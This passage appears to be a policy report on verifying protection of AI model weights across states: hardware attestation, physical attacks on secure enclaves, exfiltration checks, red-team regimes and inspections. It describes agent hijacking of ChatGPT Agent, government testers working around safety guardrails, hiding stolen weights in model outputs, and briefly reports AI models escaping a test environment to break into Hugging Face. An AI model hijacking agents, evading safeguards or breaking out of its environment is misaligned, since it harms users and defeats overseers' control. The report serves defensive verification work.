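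According to Nvidia, attestation is typically a single check at start-up. A server may then run for months, and the report would not reveal an intruder who took over the approved software after the check. The broker could ask for a new report every day, but the measurements would still mostly cover what the server loaded at the start.

The report also doesn't establish where the server is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a method that can help, which times a signal's round trip between a chip and several reference servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Tokyo receives a chip's signed reply within five milliseconds of sending its request, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. That range includes Osaka and excludes every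 other country. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. This assumes that the signing key is still inside the chip.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 two groups of university researchers broke the protected environments of Intel and AMD on servers with an older type of memory. Their attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test instruments. In October the WireTap group published TEE.fail, which also works on newer servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* puts the cost of the equipment for TEE.fail at under $1,000.

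TEE.fail defeated both guarantees that matter here. The researchers could read secrets in the protected environment and extract the keys that CPUs use to sign their reports. Someone with such a key can forge a validly signed report that an unprotected machine is protected. Because Nvidia's GPUs depend on the CPU's protected environment, the researchers could also defeat GPU attestation and run AI models without the protection.

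In the Osaka example, the broker would accept a forged report and send the decryption key to a machine from which the operator could copy the weights. The operator would need to compromise only one approved server in the building to do this.

The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. The chipmakers don't intend their products to withstand such attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers such attacks out of scope.

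Nvidia's paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including attacks such as attaching a device to a server to listen in on its data. It excludes only "sophisticated" attacks and attempts to disable the server. But Nvidia's protection depends on CPUs whose makers exclude physical attacks altogether, so a buyer who relied on the paper would have expected more protection than the whole system could deliver.

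The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejected the chipmakers' excuse in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against.

### The host controls the building

A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider may be able to accept the exclusion. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the exclusion assumes the customer trusts the provider not to attack the running hardware, even if the customer doesn't trust the provider's software or administrators. A provider that broke into its own servers would risk losing its customers.

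A host state has less to lose and more to gain. It can order the operator to admit its engineers, who would have access to both the servers and the operating system, and order the staff to keep quiet. An intelligence service can easily afford a thousand dollars, and it could practise on identical servers of its own.

Attestation is therefore better suited to protecting weights from others than from the host government. It makes theft much harder for criminals and foreign agencies that work over the internet. An intruder who took over an administrator's account, and might otherwise copy the weights, would also need a flaw in the approved software or the chips, or someone inside the building. The American government could reasonably accept the remaining risk from an ally such as Japan, but not from a rival.

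A neutral third party could solve part of the problem. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to audit software without disclosing it and recommends that the auditing machine belong to a third party with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud provider. Neutral providers are harder to find for the United States and China because many of the largest cloud providers are American or Chinese. A third country could host the key broker, which needs only a few servers, but the machines that run the model would still be in the host state's building.

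Inspectors could photograph the inside of each of those machines, seal its case and put cameras above the racks. On later visits they would look for broken seals and added parts. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Attestation would give inspectors evidence about the software between visits, while the seals and cameras would make it harder to tamper with the hardware unnoticed.

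### Who holds the root key

The certificates that the broker checks lead back to a root key, which the chipmaker controls. Anyone with Nvidia's root key could certify any other key, even one stored in a program that imitates a GPU. The program could then sign whatever measurements its owner wanted, and the broker would accept them.

This isn't a problem for the American government when it checks Nvidia's chips in Japan. But if Japan wanted to verify an American data centre with the same chips, it would have to trust that Washington hadn't made Nvidia certify a false key. Japan might trust Washington as an ally, but China would have little reason to.

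The chipmaker also has other powers. Nvidia runs separate services that verify reports, supply reference values and check whether a certificate is still valid. Intel describes a combined system in which its service and Nvidia's verify reports independently. This gives some protection against a mistake by one company, but both are American.

A verifying state could run its own broker and do the comparisons itself, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates. Using Nvidia's verification service would also reveal information about the data centre to Nvidia. The company's terms provide for collecting attestation data and allow it to collect internet addresses and information that identifies a particular GPU.

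The two governments could limit Nvidia's influence by approving only versions of the software that both had examined. A later version with a secret change would then fail the check, but so would one with an urgent security fix until both governments had approved it. Buyers who insisted on certified Infineon chips had a similar problem while the corrected library awaited evaluation.

### Chinese suspicion of American chips

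China has already objected to functions of this kind. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company sells there. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. It cited no tests of its own in the statement.

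Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware. In *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, Thubron thought this was unlikely to convince the Chinese authorities. Such a denial is indeed weak evidence to a government that suspects the manufacturer.

Nvidia has built a tool for locating its chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as software that customers could choose to install. El Español reports that in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill requiring location checks for advanced AI chips.

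Late in 2026 Nvidia made its monitoring software mandatory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The software collects data such as a chip's power use, temperature and network delays, signs the data with the chip's built-in certificate and sends it to Nvidia. American export officials can use the results to check whether the chips are still in the data centre named in the export licence.

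Nothing in this account suggests that the software can read model weights, and the companies know they have to install it. But the Chinese regulator correctly expected that the US government would want to track exported chips. The same signatures can now support both security checks and export controls, so a Chinese developer with smuggled Nvidia chips would have a strong reason to refuse attestation, even if it guarded its weights extremely well.

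Using Chinese chips would only reverse the problem, since the United States would have to trust a root key within the Chinese government's reach. The wider verification schemes between the two countries have the same problem with any equipment that one of them supplies.

### Tools that could fill the gaps

Several other tools could make up for some of these weaknesses, but most are not yet ready for use between states.

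| Tool | Stage | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of Nvidia GPUs with Intel or AMD CPUs | On sale | Unknown software on the server |
| Location checks by signal delay | In use by Nvidia | Chips in the wrong country |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | No common rules for releasing keys |
| Checks on a model's outputs | Research prototype | Slow leaks after start-up |
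| Enclosures that destroy a chip when someone tampers with it | Design for AI chips | Physical attacks |
| Purpose-built verification processors | Design | Changes after start-up, forbidden connections |

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that sends weights to a foreign data centre has to agree with the operator on which machines qualify. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in protected environments, released an open standard for such agreements, called the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange much like the one in the Osaka example, with a key broker and a single-use challenge.

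OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and on Intel and AMD servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the decryption key. The test suite has 91 checks of whether the standard's rules work as written, but it skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so a government could pass all 91 without learning anything about its own hardware.

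The standard doesn't stop the physical attacks either. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. A chipmaker can revoke the certificate of an extracted key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

A developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change. The broker can then refuse the key the next time a server requests it, but this does not protect weights the operator has already extracted.

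Two states could adapt the standard by splitting the decryption key into two random-looking parts and combining them only inside the protected environment. The developer's broker would hold one part and the verifying state's broker the other. Neither could unlock the weights alone, and the verifying state would have its own record of every machine that started the model.

However, the verifying state could then stop the model from restarting by withholding its part. An ally might accept this for a model it had borrowed. A rival would see this power as the remote shutdown that China's regulator complained about, especially if hospitals or ministries used the model. The agreement could require the broker to release its part whenever a valid report arrived, but the host would still depend on the verifying state to comply.

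### Checking what the model sends out

An intruder who took control of a server after it started with approved software could hide pieces of the weights in the answers the server sends to customers. A limit on outgoing data would slow the leak, but it has to leave room for the answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers by rerunning a sample of them. The developer logs each question and answer, together with the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server picks logged questions at random and runs the same model on them with the same seeds, which should produce almost the same words. If an answer differs too much, the security team investigates.

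The checking server's output doesn't always match the original, because tiny differences in the order of calculations can change a token. In the researchers' experiments, the server would accept more than one token at only about 2 per cent of positions. A position where it would accept *k* different tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden information, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. The sum of these limits is an upper bound on the leak, however the intruder hides the data.

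The researchers tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of conversations. For the largest model, they cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. They estimated that an intruder who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in a day through 1,000 gigabytes of answers would need more than 200 days. With ten times as much traffic, the theft would take about 20 days, so a developer would need a stricter check or less traffic per copy of the model.

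Checking an answer also takes less computation than writing it, because the server can process the whole text at once, while a model has to write it one token at a time. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which suggests that at least one leading developer is interested.

The result assumes that the checking server is honest, that nobody can alter the logs or predict the sample, and that the intruder has no other way to get data out. The threat model also excludes attackers with unrestricted physical access, such as a host state that can open the servers, so the method is much more useful against a remote intruder than against the host.

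The checking program could run in its own protected environment near Osaka and send out only the number of answers that failed, so the verifying state would not have to read customers' conversations. Attestation would confirm that the approved program had started, though the host could attack that server too. The officials would also need assurance that the log included every answer, because the program can't check answers it doesn't receive.

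### Enclosures and purpose-built processors

Protecting a server against its own host requires hardware that responds when someone opens it. Some modules that store cryptographic keys already erase the keys when they detect tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar enclosure for AI chips that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

An enclosure of this kind would make tampering easier for inspectors to detect, since a dead chip is harder to hide than a small device removed before their visit. But heat, vibration or an earthquake might set off a false alarm and destroy an expensive chip. Erasing the keys instead would be cheaper and would still protect encrypted weights. A rival intelligence service could also buy enclosures of the same type and practise until it found a way in, so the verifying state would want its own specialists to try this first.

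Scher and Thiergart also discuss a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, which puts a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could stop the weights from going to an unapproved machine by controlling which other chips the AI chip may connect to. It could also save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the developer declared. This would help detect changes after start-up, which ordinary attestation largely misses. But the snapshots might contain the weights, so they would need as much protection as the original file.

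A secure processor also needs a signing key, and the parties would have to agree on who makes the processor. This may be easier than agreeing on an AI chip, because the processor could be simpler and each side could examine the whole design. They could also cut open random samples from the production line. Both sides would still have to trust the AI chip to some extent, since it handles the weights in readable form.

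In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. They expected most of the verification methods they studied to need years of research, and doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. Until better hardware is ready, a government that fears the host state will steal its model weights has good reason to keep the most valuable ones out of that state's data centres, even if every attestation report is valid.

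## Red-team exercises that other states accept

Hardware attestation can confirm that a server started with approved software, but an attacker might still steal the model weights through a bug in that software. A red-team exercise tests for this by having skilled, authorised attackers try to break into an organisation's live systems, usually without its defenders knowing. This is the most direct evidence a verifying state could get for the resistance claim.

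Financial authorities in the European Union already accept each other's red-team exercises. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law from 2022, requires selected financial companies to undergo one at least every three years, unless their authority sets a different interval. The authority then confirms that the company followed the rules, so that other member states can recognise the exercise, according to the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). The method comes from the European Central Bank's handbook on Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

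### An attack on a payments company

Suppose the German authority selects a payments company that also does business in France. The company appoints a control team, a few senior people who run the exercise and keep it secret. Everyone else who defends the company's systems belongs to the blue team and must not find out, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

The control team first proposes a scope by listing the company's critical functions, such as processing card payments, and explaining why it has included or left out each one. The authority has to approve the list, which makes it harder for the company to leave out its weakest system.

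An outside intelligence firm then typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the company and how. Its staff look for leaked passwords, software with known flaws and details that employees have posted online. They propose scenarios based on the methods of real attackers, and the control team chooses at least three. One must involve interrupting a service, one corrupting data, and one exposing confidential information, which is the closest of the three to stealing model weights.

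The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets minimum standards for the attackers. An outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such work and two more testers with at least two years each. Their plan names specific targets, called "flags", such as a customer database. They attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. They might send a deceptive email to an employee, take over that person's laptop and move from there to other machines until they reach a flag. They report their progress every week to the control team and the authority's test manager.

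If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network, so they can try the next stage. The testers' final report must list every leg-up. A live attack can crash systems or damage data, so the head of the control team may suspend it.

### An attestation without a verdict

When the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about it. The testers have four weeks to report which flags they reached and how. The blue team writes its own report, with log entries for everything it detected, and the two sides replay the attack together. All of this has to happen within ten weeks. Once the authority has checked both reports, the company has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing each weakness.

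Finally, the authority issues an attestation. It gives the dates of the exercise, the length of the attack in days, the functions in scope and any that the testers didn't get to. It also states whether the company used its own employees as testers and lists the documents the authority examined. The authority doesn't have to report whether the testers reached any flags, so a company that lost every flag can get the same attestation as one that lost none.

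The ECB treats the exercises as a way to learn, not as tests that companies "pass or fail", and describes them as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". This makes practical sense, because if a company could lose its licence when the red team captured a flag, the control team would have a strong reason to pick easy scenarios or warn the defenders. The test manager can declare an exercise invalid for foul play, but only if they detect it.

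A verifying state would still find such an attestation frustrating, because it would learn that competent people had attacked a developer for 84 days but not whether they had obtained the model weights.

### What crosses the border

The French authority can ask for more than the attestation. It has 20 working days to join the exercise, as an observer or by assigning its own test manager. The German authority normally leads the exercise and must send four of the seven main documents to an observer.

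| Document | Contents | Sent to observers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope document | Critical functions and the systems behind those in the exercise | Yes |
| Threat intelligence report | Likely attackers, leaked passwords, scenarios | Not required |
| Testers' report | Successful and failed attacks, flaws and their causes | Not required |
| Defenders' report | Detections and log entries | Not required |
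| Summary report | Attack paths, flags reached, flaws found | Yes |
| Remediation plan | Each weakness, the proposed repair and who is responsible | Yes |
| Attestation | Dates, scope, length of the attack | Yes |

An observer therefore learns whether the attack succeeded. The German authority can have sensitive details, such as machine names and network addresses, removed from the summary. A French test manager who takes part fully also attends meetings and helps make decisions during the exercise.

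If the French authority recognizes the exercise in Germany, the company does not need a second one in France, because the German exercise can cover the group's systems across the EU. The French authority can recognize the exercise without concluding that the company is secure.

European authorities can rely on each other partly because they share a law and a body that oversees the testing method. The ECB hosts a centre that reviews each country's version of TIBER-EU. The ECB is also the testing authority for the most significant banks and has adopted the same framework for them, Regulation Tomorrow reports.

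States need an agreement to accept each other's exercises, even when their methods are similar. Britain's scheme for financial companies, CBEST, overlaps substantially with the European one. But an EU authority can't accept a CBEST exercise in place of its own, according to doratlpt.pages.dev, an unofficial guide with no named author. A bank with operations in London and Frankfurt would have to go through both.

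Nothing in the ECB's framework limits it to finance, so a country could extend it to AI developers. Non-European allies would need a treaty or similar agreement before they could accept the results.

### Government attacks on AI products

In 2025, American and British government specialists attacked OpenAI's products with the company's consent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American team, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer for its user.

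The vulnerabilities at first looked useless because of other protections, a view that OpenAI attributes to CAISI and CyberScoop attributes to OpenAI's engineers. The CAISI team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker manipulates the material an AI agent relies on so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

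An attack that works half the time is very dangerous, because someone who makes five independent attempts has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can also easily underestimate a flaw. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported two bugs as harmless.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models to cause biological harm. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, as well as models without some of their guardrails, and let them see the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. This help resembled the leg-ups given to testers in European red-team exercises. From May to August, AISI looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.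 Towards the end, finding an attack that worked reliably against the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

Both teams tested products and safeguards, but neither tested the protection of the weights. Someone who hijacked ChatGPT Agent would have controlled one user's session, not the servers where OpenAI stores its models. The UK AI Security Institute says it aims to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Its work with OpenAI is evidence that a foreign government's specialists can get deep access to an American developer.

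### No public test of weight theft

No government appears to have publicly reported an attempt to take a developer's model weights in a red-team exercise. CAISI could plausibly run such an exercise. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's task as helping to protect American companies from AI security risks, including malicious cyber actors.

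Governments may have done such tests in secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, has a key role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, August 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House has also been working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Either effort could include attacks on weight storage, but the results would help a foreign government only if Washington shared them.

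### What failed attacks can prove

Testers who get the weights out have proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that such attempts probably don't succeed very often.

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

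*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Higher values of *p* would make the result even more surprising, so the testers can reasonably rule them out, but they can't rule out lower values.

| Failed attempts | Upper bound on the chance of success per attempt | Chance that a thief at this bound succeeds at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
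| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Ten failed attempts are consistent with a true chance of success of one in a million or one in four, so the bound is not an estimate of how weak the defences are.

A European exercise requires only three attack scenarios. If testers failed to break in each time, and each scenario counted as one independent attempt, the chance of a similar attempt succeeding could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to below 1 per cent would require 299 failed attempts and no successes, which would take about 69 years if each attempt lasted 12 weeks and they ran one after another.

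A developer can learn more from each week of testing by giving the testers an ordinary employee's account at the start. A remote thief has to get into the network, reach the weights and then get them out, but testers who start with an account can spend all their time on the later stages. Suppose they fail all 30 attempts. A thief with the same skills who starts outside can't have a better chance than one who is already inside, so the 9.5 per cent upper bound on the testers' chance of success also applies to the outside thief.

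### Why real exercises tell us less

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but the same testers tend to use the same tools and overlook the same flaws. If 30 attempts are ten variations on each of three ideas, they may provide little more evidence than three attempts. Also, if a developer repairs a flaw after the tenth attempt, the next 20 test a different system, so it would be wrong to add all 30 together.

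The testers are also weaker than the attackers a verifying state fears most. The European rules normally require at least three testers, who must attack for at least 12 weeks, for a minimum of 36 person-weeks of work. The draft SL5 standard considers an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years. One year of such an operation is 52,000 person-weeks, more than 1,400 times that minimum.

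The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and face no legal or ethical limits. Its testers may deceive an employee by phone, with the company's consent, but they can't blackmail an administrator or threaten his family. Leg-ups from the control team are meant to make up for some of this. For example, the team could give the testers an administrator's password to represent what a spy might obtain through blackmail.

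A government could offer its own intelligence specialists, who know more than commercial testers. But an intelligence service has good reason not to use its best methods in an exercise at an ally's company. If it exploited a secret flaw in a common firewall, the developer might record the attack and work out how it was done. The firewall's maker would then fix the flaw, and the service could no longer use it against its real targets. European rules would increase this risk, because they require testers to list the techniques they used and defenders to list what they saw.

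The service could instead ask for a leg-up, telling the organisers to assume that an attacker has taken over the firewall without revealing whether it knows how to do so. The testers would then find out whether the remaining defences protect the weights. But other governments would learn from the request that the firewall was worth worrying about, which the service might not want either. A verifying state should therefore assume that an exercise covers known methods and some simulated ones, but leaves out the best secret ones.

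### AI and the age of a result

Attackers can improve while a developer's defences stay the same. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent itself. A year later, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Failed attacks by human testers in early 2025 would be weak evidence that a developer could stop such models.

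AI could help an attacker in two ways. A more capable model may find flaws that earlier testers missed, which raises each attempt's chance of success, and a cheaper model lets the attacker make more attempts. Suppose a criminal group can afford ten attempts a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of getting the weights. Its chance of getting them that year is about 1 per cent. If AI doubles the number of attempts the group can afford every six months, it will be able to make 640 a year after three years, and its chance will be about 47 per cent, even if the defences are no worse than before. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, and defenders may notice 640 of them, but the example shows why the three-year interval for banks would be too long for AI developers.

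Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI already has AI models search its systems for possible attack paths, such as excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Automated testers could also make hundreds of attempts affordable, but a verifying state should be careful not to count 300 runs of one model as 300 independent tests, because they may all miss the same flaw.

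It would make more sense for a result to expire when attackers' tools improve than on a fixed date. The report could name the most capable AI model the testers had, and the result would lapse when a clearly better one became available. The developer would then repeat the exercise with the new model, and could run the automated part within days and bring back the human testers less often.

### A trial with dummy weights

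Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan want to test an American developer without putting its real model at risk. The developer builds a copy of the system that stores its weights, with the same servers, key-storage module, approval software and limits on outgoing data. In place of the weights, the copy holds a one-terabyte file of random numbers. The testers can't guess or compress random numbers, so they have to get the file itself out.

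The three governments choose the testers together, and each can reject a candidate. In the European scheme, the company picks the testers and the authority can object. That works for a bank and its own regulator, but it would give a foreign government too little say. The testers start from several agreed positions: the open internet, a researcher's account, an administrator's account, and the access of a technician from an outside maintenance firm. The governments agree in advance how many attempts the testers get from each position.

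The organisers also have to decide what counts as success. If outgoing data is limited to one megabit per second, copying the whole file would take longer than a 12-week attack, so a team that had completely defeated the defences could still run out of time. The organisers could instead count the theft of 1 per cent of the file as success, which takes about 22 hours, and record whether the defenders noticed before then. If the defenders did notice, the organisers would also need to check that the defenders could have stopped the transfer.

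At the end, all three governments receive a short report giving the number of attempts from each position, how many succeeded, how long the defenders took to notice, and which leg-ups the testers had. The report contains more than a European attestation but doesn't reveal the attack paths, which stay with the developer and the testers until the developer has made its repairs. The testers then try the same attacks again.

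The developer would take a risk even with dummy weights, because a way into the copy is probably also a way into the original. A tester working for an intelligence service could pass it on. The testers could work on machines that never leave the developer's building, as METR and Redwood's researchers did at OpenAI, but they could still remember a simple flaw. The governments would also have to promise to disclose every weakness at once. A rival's developer would be unlikely to let these testers in, and attacking it covertly could look like a real theft.

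The copy would also be an imperfect substitute for the real storage system. The governments would need evidence that the two matched, which they could get by comparing software measurements and settings, but they would still miss some differences. A system built for an exercise has no forgotten old accounts or shortcuts that engineers added to meet deadlines. Its defenders also know that an attack is coming, whereas European financial authorities take great care to keep defenders unaware of their tests.

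A second exercise could fill part of this gap. The developer would hide a dummy file among the real weights, with the same protection, and American testers would then attack the live systems. Only a small control team would know about the exercise. British and Japanese officials would observe and receive the summary and the repair plan. They would have to trust the Americans' description of the attack, but they could compare it with what their own testers had found on the copy. For example, if the live attack succeeded through an old account that the copy lacked, they would know that the copy had made the live systems look more secure than they were.

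Neither exercise would settle the coverage claim, since the testers might never find an unlisted copy. But the governments could randomly choose a few locations from the developer's inventory and put a dummy file in each, so the developer couldn't concentrate its best defences on the one system it expected the testers to attack.

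## Inspection between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's testers attack its AI developers. But American officials have visited Chinese companies for more than twenty years to check how the companies use American technology.

### American visits to Chinese companies

An American manufacturer that wants to sell a precision machine tool to a factory in Chengdu may need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because the tool could also make missile parts. BIS may later want to conduct an end-use check to confirm that the tool is still in the factory and is being used as the buyer described.

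In April 2004, the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters agreeing on terms for such visits. An American export control officer asks the ministry for a visit, the ministry arranges it with the company, and Chinese officials accompany the officer. The company therefore knows in advance who is coming and why, and the visit can't happen without the ministry's help.

This is often good enough for a machine tool, which weighs several tonnes and has a serial number. It would work much worse for model weights, because an officer who finds the file in the right place can't tell from that whether someone has copied it.

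Former BIS officials complained that the ministry had historically blocked American efforts to complete the checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

### A deadline of 60 days

Since 7 October 2022, BIS has put a company on the Unverified List if it has not completed a check within 60 days of the request. The listing makes it harder for Americans to export to the company. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that if the host government's lack of cooperation holds up the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the much stricter Entity List. WSGR's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) points out that a company willing to be checked can suffer for its government's refusal.

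BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List that day, including YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. BIS had failed to complete checks on them "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control", according to the rule in the Federal Register (2022). It also removed nine Chinese parties that it had verified.

The threat seems to have worked, at least for a time. In early December Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the ministry had become more forthcoming, but he had seen such changes of attitude before and didn't know how long this one would last. BIS removed another 27 entities from the list that month after verifying them, according to a law firm's note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. China was also beginning to lift its pandemic restrictions, which may explain part of the change.

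China's government had a reason to allow the visits, since its companies wanted American goods. BIS could try to use AI chips the same way, for example by licensing a shipment only if the buyer let an American officer check how it protected its weights. But this leverage is shrinking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can get under licence, while they tried to build their own (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). President Trump said the same month that he would accept selling China no chips (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

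The 2004 understanding also covers American goods in China. But an agreement on AI security would have to apply to developers in both countries, so a developer in San Francisco would have to receive Chinese officials.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has rules for inspections between states that distrust each other. The United States and China are both members and accept routine inspections of the chemical sites they declare. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body.

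A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, and they can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The accusing state may send an observer only if the host agrees.

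Once the inspectors are inside, the host has a right to managed access, which lets it protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a banned substance, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. It may also ask them to pick a given number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

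The time limits would be far too long for AI. A chemical plant can't remove every trace of a nerve agent in 108 hours, but an engineer could erase a copy of the weights in minutes, or carry it past the vehicle checks on a drive. Logging off the computers would also defeat the purpose, because an AI inspector needs to see what is on them.

An AI agreement could shield model weights and code from inspectors. Inspectors might pick a storage server and watch an engineer search it for very large files. The screen would show only each file's size and its hash, the fixed-length fingerprint that attestation also uses. The inspectors could compare these with the developer's register of copies. A slightly altered or encrypted copy would have a different hash, so the developer would have to explain every large file that didn't match, including files split into smaller pieces.

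No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since it took effect, so nobody has tested the convention's strictest procedure on an unwilling host. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. An agreement on model weights would therefore do better to rely on frequent routine visits, which don't require one government to accuse the other.

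### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Most proposals for verification between the United States and China concern how states train and use AI. Parts of these proposals could help with theft resistance, but they mainly assume it or list it as future work.

In a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, Scher and Thiergart set three example goals. A verifying state should be able to locate the other's AI chips, check that no large training run is under way at a known data centre, and confirm that a safety test used the right model. Inspectors could start on the first goal immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

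To check for forbidden training runs, inspectors compare the chip-hours a data centre had available with the chip-hours its register accounts for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days. If its register accounts for 23 million, the remaining million isn't enough for a forbidden run that would need five million. The inspectors then have to check whether the register is accurate, which they could do by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results.

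Those samples may contain the developer's weights, code and data. Scher and Thiergart would therefore run them in a data centre that both states trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". They also list protecting weights from theft as a task that has to start early. So their scheme depends on good security but doesn't measure it.

One measure they suggest, limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, could serve both purposes. Each group could still answer text questions but couldn't exchange enough data to join a large training run, and the limit would also slow a thief who tried to copy the weights out.

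*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader scheme with six layers. A verifying state should check that declared work is what the developer claims, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work. The first layer uses security features in the AI chips. The second uses network taps, which intercept data passing between chips. The third uses sensors that measure things like power consumption. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

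Each layer, if fully built, is meant to provide enough evidence on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The three layers that depend on people are closer to being ready. The paper is an early working draft that had not been formally peer reviewed.

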